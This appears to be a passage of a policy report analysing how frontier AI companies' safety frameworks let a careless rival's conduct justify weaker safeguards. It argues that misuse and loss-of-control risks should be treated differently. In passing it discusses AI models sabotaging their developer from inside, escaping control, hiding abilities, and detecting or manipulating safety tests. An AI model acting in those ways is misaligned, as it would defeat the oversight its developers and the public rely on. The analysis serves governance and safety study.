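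A rule that applied to all competing developers would remove much of the objection among the companies it covers. If both developers in the worked example had to take the extra time the precaution requires, the careful one would keep its 60 percent chance and the total risk would fall to 15 percent, or lower if the rule also made the rival safer. But an American law would not bind a Chinese lab. If American companies lead by six or seven months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a third and a half of that lead, and repeated waits could eliminate the rest unless chip controls or faster progress restored it.

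At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, senior Chinese figures again rejected a slowdown. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, as saying "development is paramount". Yet Gao would accept restrictions on systems that can exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, a concern that overlaps with what Amodei wants a speed limit to prevent. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, called for mandatory incident reporting and for China and the United States to agree on what counts as an incident. In September the two countries announced a system for notifying each other of AI incidents, but its status is unclear. The officials expected to develop it do not appear to have met about it at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November.

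## How companies' safety policies treat the two risks

Governments are discussing common rules, but developers still write most of the limits on frontier AI themselves. If the argument is right, when a rival is careless, a developer's policy may allow weaker safeguards against misuse in response, but should rarely allow weaker protection against the developer's own model escaping or sabotaging the developer's work.

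Companies' most detailed clauses about rivals do not make this distinction. Anthropic's newer policy comes closer to making it, but its firmest promise still concerns misuse.

### The clauses about rivals

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly take rivals' models into account when judging the risk from their own.

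Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its safety restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". A clearly bad actor would have to be scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would have to be useful in stopping it. Anthropic would also consult governments first. This exception resembles the argument that a safe model might protect people from an unsafe one, and it does not assume that safeguards lose their value when others lack them.

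Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024 and kept it in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". But if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", reasoning that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

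In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerously capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts. It must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It deleted that line in September but kept a narrower claim that some measures lose much of their social value "if not broadly applied". The company may also lower the security around a model's weights if publicly available models with weaker security are about as capable.

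The other three companies make the comparison when they decide whether a model is dangerous at all. Meta's February 2025 framework classes a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Microsoft considers how much a model adds to what people can already use, including open-weight models. Amazon considers whether a model gives attackers material help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models.

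### Which clauses reach loss of control

| Company and date | What a careless rival can change | Does this reach loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Any safeguard that its thresholds require | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards in any category it tracks | Yes, through AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Security of weights, and other measures it does not name | Unclear |
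| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model counts as critical | Unclear |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | How much danger a model seems to add | Unclear |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Whether a model counts as dangerous | No, Amazon applies it to hacking and weapons of mass destruction |

One of Anthropic's thresholds in version 2.2 was for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic said the main danger at that threshold was AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, and that theft of the weights was generally not relevant. Once a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to identify the risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. The exception for careless rivals applied to every threshold, so on paper Anthropic could have used a rival's failure to do this work as an excuse to do less of it.

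Anthropic's reasoning works for misuse by an attacker who can switch to a rival's model, but not for sabotage by Anthropic's own models inside the company. The exception was also too broad for misuse, because it could apply when a rival was only about to pass a threshold. Attackers have no substitute yet at that point, so safeguards help most then.

OpenAI's clause is as broad as Anthropic's was, but its conditions are stricter. Suppose a rival's model has a 10 percent chance of causing a permanent catastrophe and OpenAI's has a 1 percent chance. If OpenAI relaxed its protections until its own risk reached 9 percent, it would still be more careful than the rival. But if the risks are independent, the total would rise from 10.9 percent to 18.1 percent, which is surely a meaningful increase. An honest reading of the condition against meaningfully increasing total risk would therefore stop OpenAI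 from using the clause for loss of control, except in unusual cases such as a flaw that both models share. However, OpenAI judges this itself, and it could have left AI self-improvement out of the clause.

Meta's test works for misalignment but misses some misuse. It would count an attack that a misaligned model starts by itself, because the attack could not happen without that particular model. But if two companies release equally useful models without safeguards, an attacker can use either one, so neither is essential. In the earlier misuse example, the two models together raise an attacker's chance of success from 2 percent to 10 percent, and neither would count as critical.

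Google DeepMind's clause on weight security fits the argument fairly well. If free models are as good as Google's, Google gains little by guarding its own, because a thief who fails to steal it could download a similar one. Google's wider statement about measures that need the whole industry is harder to assess, because Google doesn't name the measures. That statement would be true of many misuse safeguards but false of keeping test agents off the internet.

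### What Anthropic promises to do alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets out four capability thresholds. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and what it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends to the industry |
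|---|---|---|
| Models that significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present filters, access controls, jailbreak testing and security at least as strong | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Models that let a well-funded team design new weapons without one of the few hundred leading specialists | Extend the same protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security against theft far beyond today's |
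| Misaligned systems with wide access in important settings | Publish their abilities and tendencies, its monitoring practices and the overall risk | A strong argument that they will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Log and analyse all critical development work, test alignment, improve security and jailbreak testing, and publish externally reviewed reports | Strong arguments covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models' own goals |

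Anthropic makes its firmest promise in the first row, where it names the protections, commits not to weaken them, and expects to meet the industry standard continuously. This promise is most useful while open-weight models lag behind in biology. Once those models catch up, it will mainly stop people who don't switch to them. The firmest promise would seem to belong in the third row, where acting alone should achieve the most, but there the company promises only to report on the state of its systems.

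Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation on misaligned systems but doesn't guarantee it, because models may become able to detect and manipulate tests. That is a fair reason not to promise a result, but a weaker one not to promise particular measures, such as isolating test agents or reviewing the code that models write. The company partly makes up for this with a general rule that turns the protections described in its Risk Reports, the safety assessments it publishes every three to six months, into soft commitments. It must keep to those protections or track and report noteworthy changes.

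The plans for automated research are much more specific. Anthropic intends to centralise records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from its published principles. These measures mostly reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models and staff, so they would be nearly as valuable even if every other developer were reckless.

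One recommendation to the industry is that a developer should show that not even its chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe. As with the coups discussed earlier, insiders can't easily switch to a rival's system, so a company that adopted this standard would achieve a lot even if its rivals did not. Anthropic's record-keeping plan goes some way towards meeting the standard, but the full standard is still only a recommendation.

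Anthropic justifies the split with the lost-lead objection, which is a reason not to promise a pause. But many of the recommended measures, such as dividing access inside the company, don't require one.

### When Anthropic may point to its rivals

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy no longer contains the clause that let the company lower its safeguards because a rival lacked them. Anthropic may still argue that its models add little to the risk already posed by other developers' models. If it concludes that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and relies partly on that argument to go ahead, it must publish how its models and protections compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to seek regulation.

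Normally the chief executive and a senior official called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small.

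These rules improve on version 2.2 by making the reasoning visible, but they don't distinguish between kinds of risk. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own risks are relatively lower in view of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A 1 percent risk of losing control looks small beside a rival's 10 percent, but it still adds 0.9 percentage points to the total risk if the two are independent. Before approving such an argument, the board could also ask for an explanation of how a rival's model would cause the same harm anyway.

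In practice, Anthropic seems to assess misalignment without comparing its models with rivals' models. The misalignment chapter of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. None of the eight involves such a comparison.

An appendix to the policy contains promises that do depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated research threshold.

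| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay until it can, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it does |
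| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

No promise in the table covers a race in which rivals are close behind and careless. The first row doesn't bind Anthropic if its lead is small, and the second doesn't bind it if even one competitor is reckless. Anthropic writes that it would still "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, and it had made clear in April that it remained free to pause. The policy therefore leaves delay in such a race to the company's discretion.

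This became a practical question in November. Anthropic considers the automated research threshold met if it sees or expects AI capabilities improving at twice their normal pace and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and other unpublished data. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors five days after the review that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold,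 though it was uncertain about this.

As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is going. Even so, the appendix probably doesn't require Anthropic to delay, because clear evidence that no competitor is close would be hard to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Anthropic's best model on one capabilities index that month.

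Anthropic has slowed down anyway, with the 14-day wait and the postponed training run described earlier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the postponement let Anthropic move staff to security and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those fixes make it harder for outsiders to steal its models, and may also make it harder for its own agents to misbehave unnoticed. Anthropic has therefore done more than its written policies promise, but outsiders can't rely on these voluntary steps as they could on a written promise.

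### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which contains its clause on rivals. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly date from 2023. OpenAI also said it was building in alignment and security protections earlier and spending more computing power on understanding how its systems reason and act. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the new monitoring requires about 20 percent more computing power.

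That is a large expense for a company in a close race, and OpenAI took it on without waiting for its rivals. Much of the benefit should remain even when rivals are careless, because the monitoring covers models during development, before customers can misuse them.

The April 2025 text still seems to have been current in early December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's protections at three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes. When staff use the models, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. It combines protection against misalignment with protection against misuse only at the last stage, when customers get access. This order fits what happened at Hugging Face, where a model that OpenAI never meant to sell did most of the damage.

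The new framework could keep the clause on rivals for biological weapons and hacking but drop it for AI self-improvement. If OpenAI keeps the clause as it is, the policy will still allow the company to cite another developer's recklessness when deciding how closely to watch its own models.

### Why comparisons with rivals go wrong

According to Williams and colleagues, a company can justify weaker safeguards by comparing itself with a rival only if it correctly determines that the rival's model has the dangerous ability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that weakening its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. If a company had an 80 percent chance of being right about each, and its errors were independent, it would be right about all three only 51 percent of the time.

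It is difficult for a company to tell whether a rival's model has crossed a threshold. Companies can be unsure even about their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it had not yet established whether the model had crossed a threshold. A company knows much less about a rival's model, and public claims about models can be exaggerated. Judging a rival's protections is harder still, because developers keep some of them secret and testers may not notice others from a model's behaviour. Competition also gives a company a motive to overrate its own protections and underrate everyone else's.

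This problem has become easier for misuse of open-weight models, because anyone can test a published model and government institutes now do. OpenAI and Anthropic have also evaluated each other's systems, a practice that Williams and colleagues think could support such comparisons. But for misalignment, the most important facts are about models that a rival uses only internally. Before July 2026, no competitor could have estimated the danger from OpenAI's research prototype, and OpenAI itself had misjudged it. A company that relaxes its protections against loss of control because of a rival therefore relies on the comparison it is least able to make.

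Accurate comparisons could still wear down standards in two ways. One is a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible developer sets the standard and the others quickly follow. Suppose one of five developers poses a 10 percent risk of a permanent catastrophe, the other four pose 1 percent each, and the risks are independent. The total risk is 13.5 percent. If the four relax their standards until each poses a 9 percent risk, still slightly less than the worst developer, the total rises to 38.3 percent.

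The same slide would not immediately add to misuse risk if the models were equally useful and every attacker had already moved to the careless company's model. But if that company later restored its safeguards, attackers could switch to four other unguarded models, when without the slide they would have had none.

The other way is slower, and Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog in slowly heating water. Each company takes steps that add only a little risk, and nobody tracks the sum. If six companies, starting from no risk, each raised their own misalignment risk by 0.4 points every half year, their combined risk would reach about 9 percent after two years. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of the same problem, which it calls "risk creep".

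The sum of such steps is visible only if companies measure risk from a fixed date, which Chen and Alaga call a pre-AI baseline. Anthropic does this for new biological weapons, using as its baseline what a team could do with only the best models of 2023. A rival's model therefore can't stop one of Anthropic's from counting as dangerous. Anthropic considers rivals only afterwards, when it decides what to do about the danger, and the rules on disclosure then apply. Meta and Microsoft consider rivals from the start, so a model that would have caused alarm in 2023 might never count as dangerous.

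The choice of baseline usually matters much less for misalignment than for misuse. A company that had to choose one rule for every category would therefore lose little on misalignment by using a fixed date, but it might sometimes maintain misuse safeguards that attackers can easily avoid.

Companies have some answers to these criticisms. To prevent a race to the bottom, OpenAI requires itself to stay more protective than the rival, announce the change and share evidence. These conditions would slow such a race, but in the example of the five developers, each company can stay more protective than the worst one while the total risk nearly triples. Anthropic requires board approval, which adds people who could refuse, though they still work for or oversee the same company.

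In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that good practice spreads through a "Race to the Top". He asks new Anthropic employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in those practices. This is his account of his own company, and the approach probably works best among American developers who compete for the same staff. His argument is also a reason to make promises that don't depend on what rivals do, because other companies would have little to copy if Anthropic dropped a practice whenever they lacked it.

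Amodei also writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can see what it is doing, and whether the developer will hold it back. This is close to the argument's claim. His company has committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, whatever other companies do. If rivals did the same, each company would have better information about the others' actual practices.

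Comparisons with rivals can also raise standards. Williams and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones. Anthropic's promise to match competitors that have strong protections can likewise raise standards. A company avoids the problems above when it treats its rivals' protections as a minimum rather than an excuse for weaker ones.

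### The European code and the Chinese commitments

GovAI writes that companies' safety policies served as a foundation for California's and New York's laws on frontier AI and for the EU's AI Act, so a badly written exception could spread from a company's policy into law.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI separates safety mitigations, which limit what a model does, from security mitigations, which protect it from theft. Williams and colleagues read the code as allowing developers to compare themselves with open-weight models when deciding on security. It is less clear whether developers may do the same for safety, and the AI Act doesn't settle it.

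The permission for security is reasonable. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing one, and a careless user could have the same kind of accident with the free copy. The uncertainty about safety is more serious, because safety includes measures against both misuse and loss of control. A regulator who wanted to follow the argument could allow comparisons with other models for misuse measures but not for measures against loss of control. A general permission would let a developer cite a Chinese model's weak refusals as a reason to monitor its own agents less.

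Chinese safety documents offer less detail. The AI Safety Commitments that DeepSeek and others signed in December 2024 do not centre on red lines, so outsiders can learn little from them about how a signatory would respond to a model that was resisting control. They also contain few specific duties that a signatory could drop because a rival was careless.

Shanghai AI Lab's framework, which does cover loss of control, is more concrete. The lab is the only Chinese organisation among the thirteen that Williams and colleagues counted, and it is not among the six they found comparing themselves with rivals. The lab may simply not have considered making such a comparison. Still, as worded, its framework relies less on other developers' carelessness than the policies of the largest American companies do.
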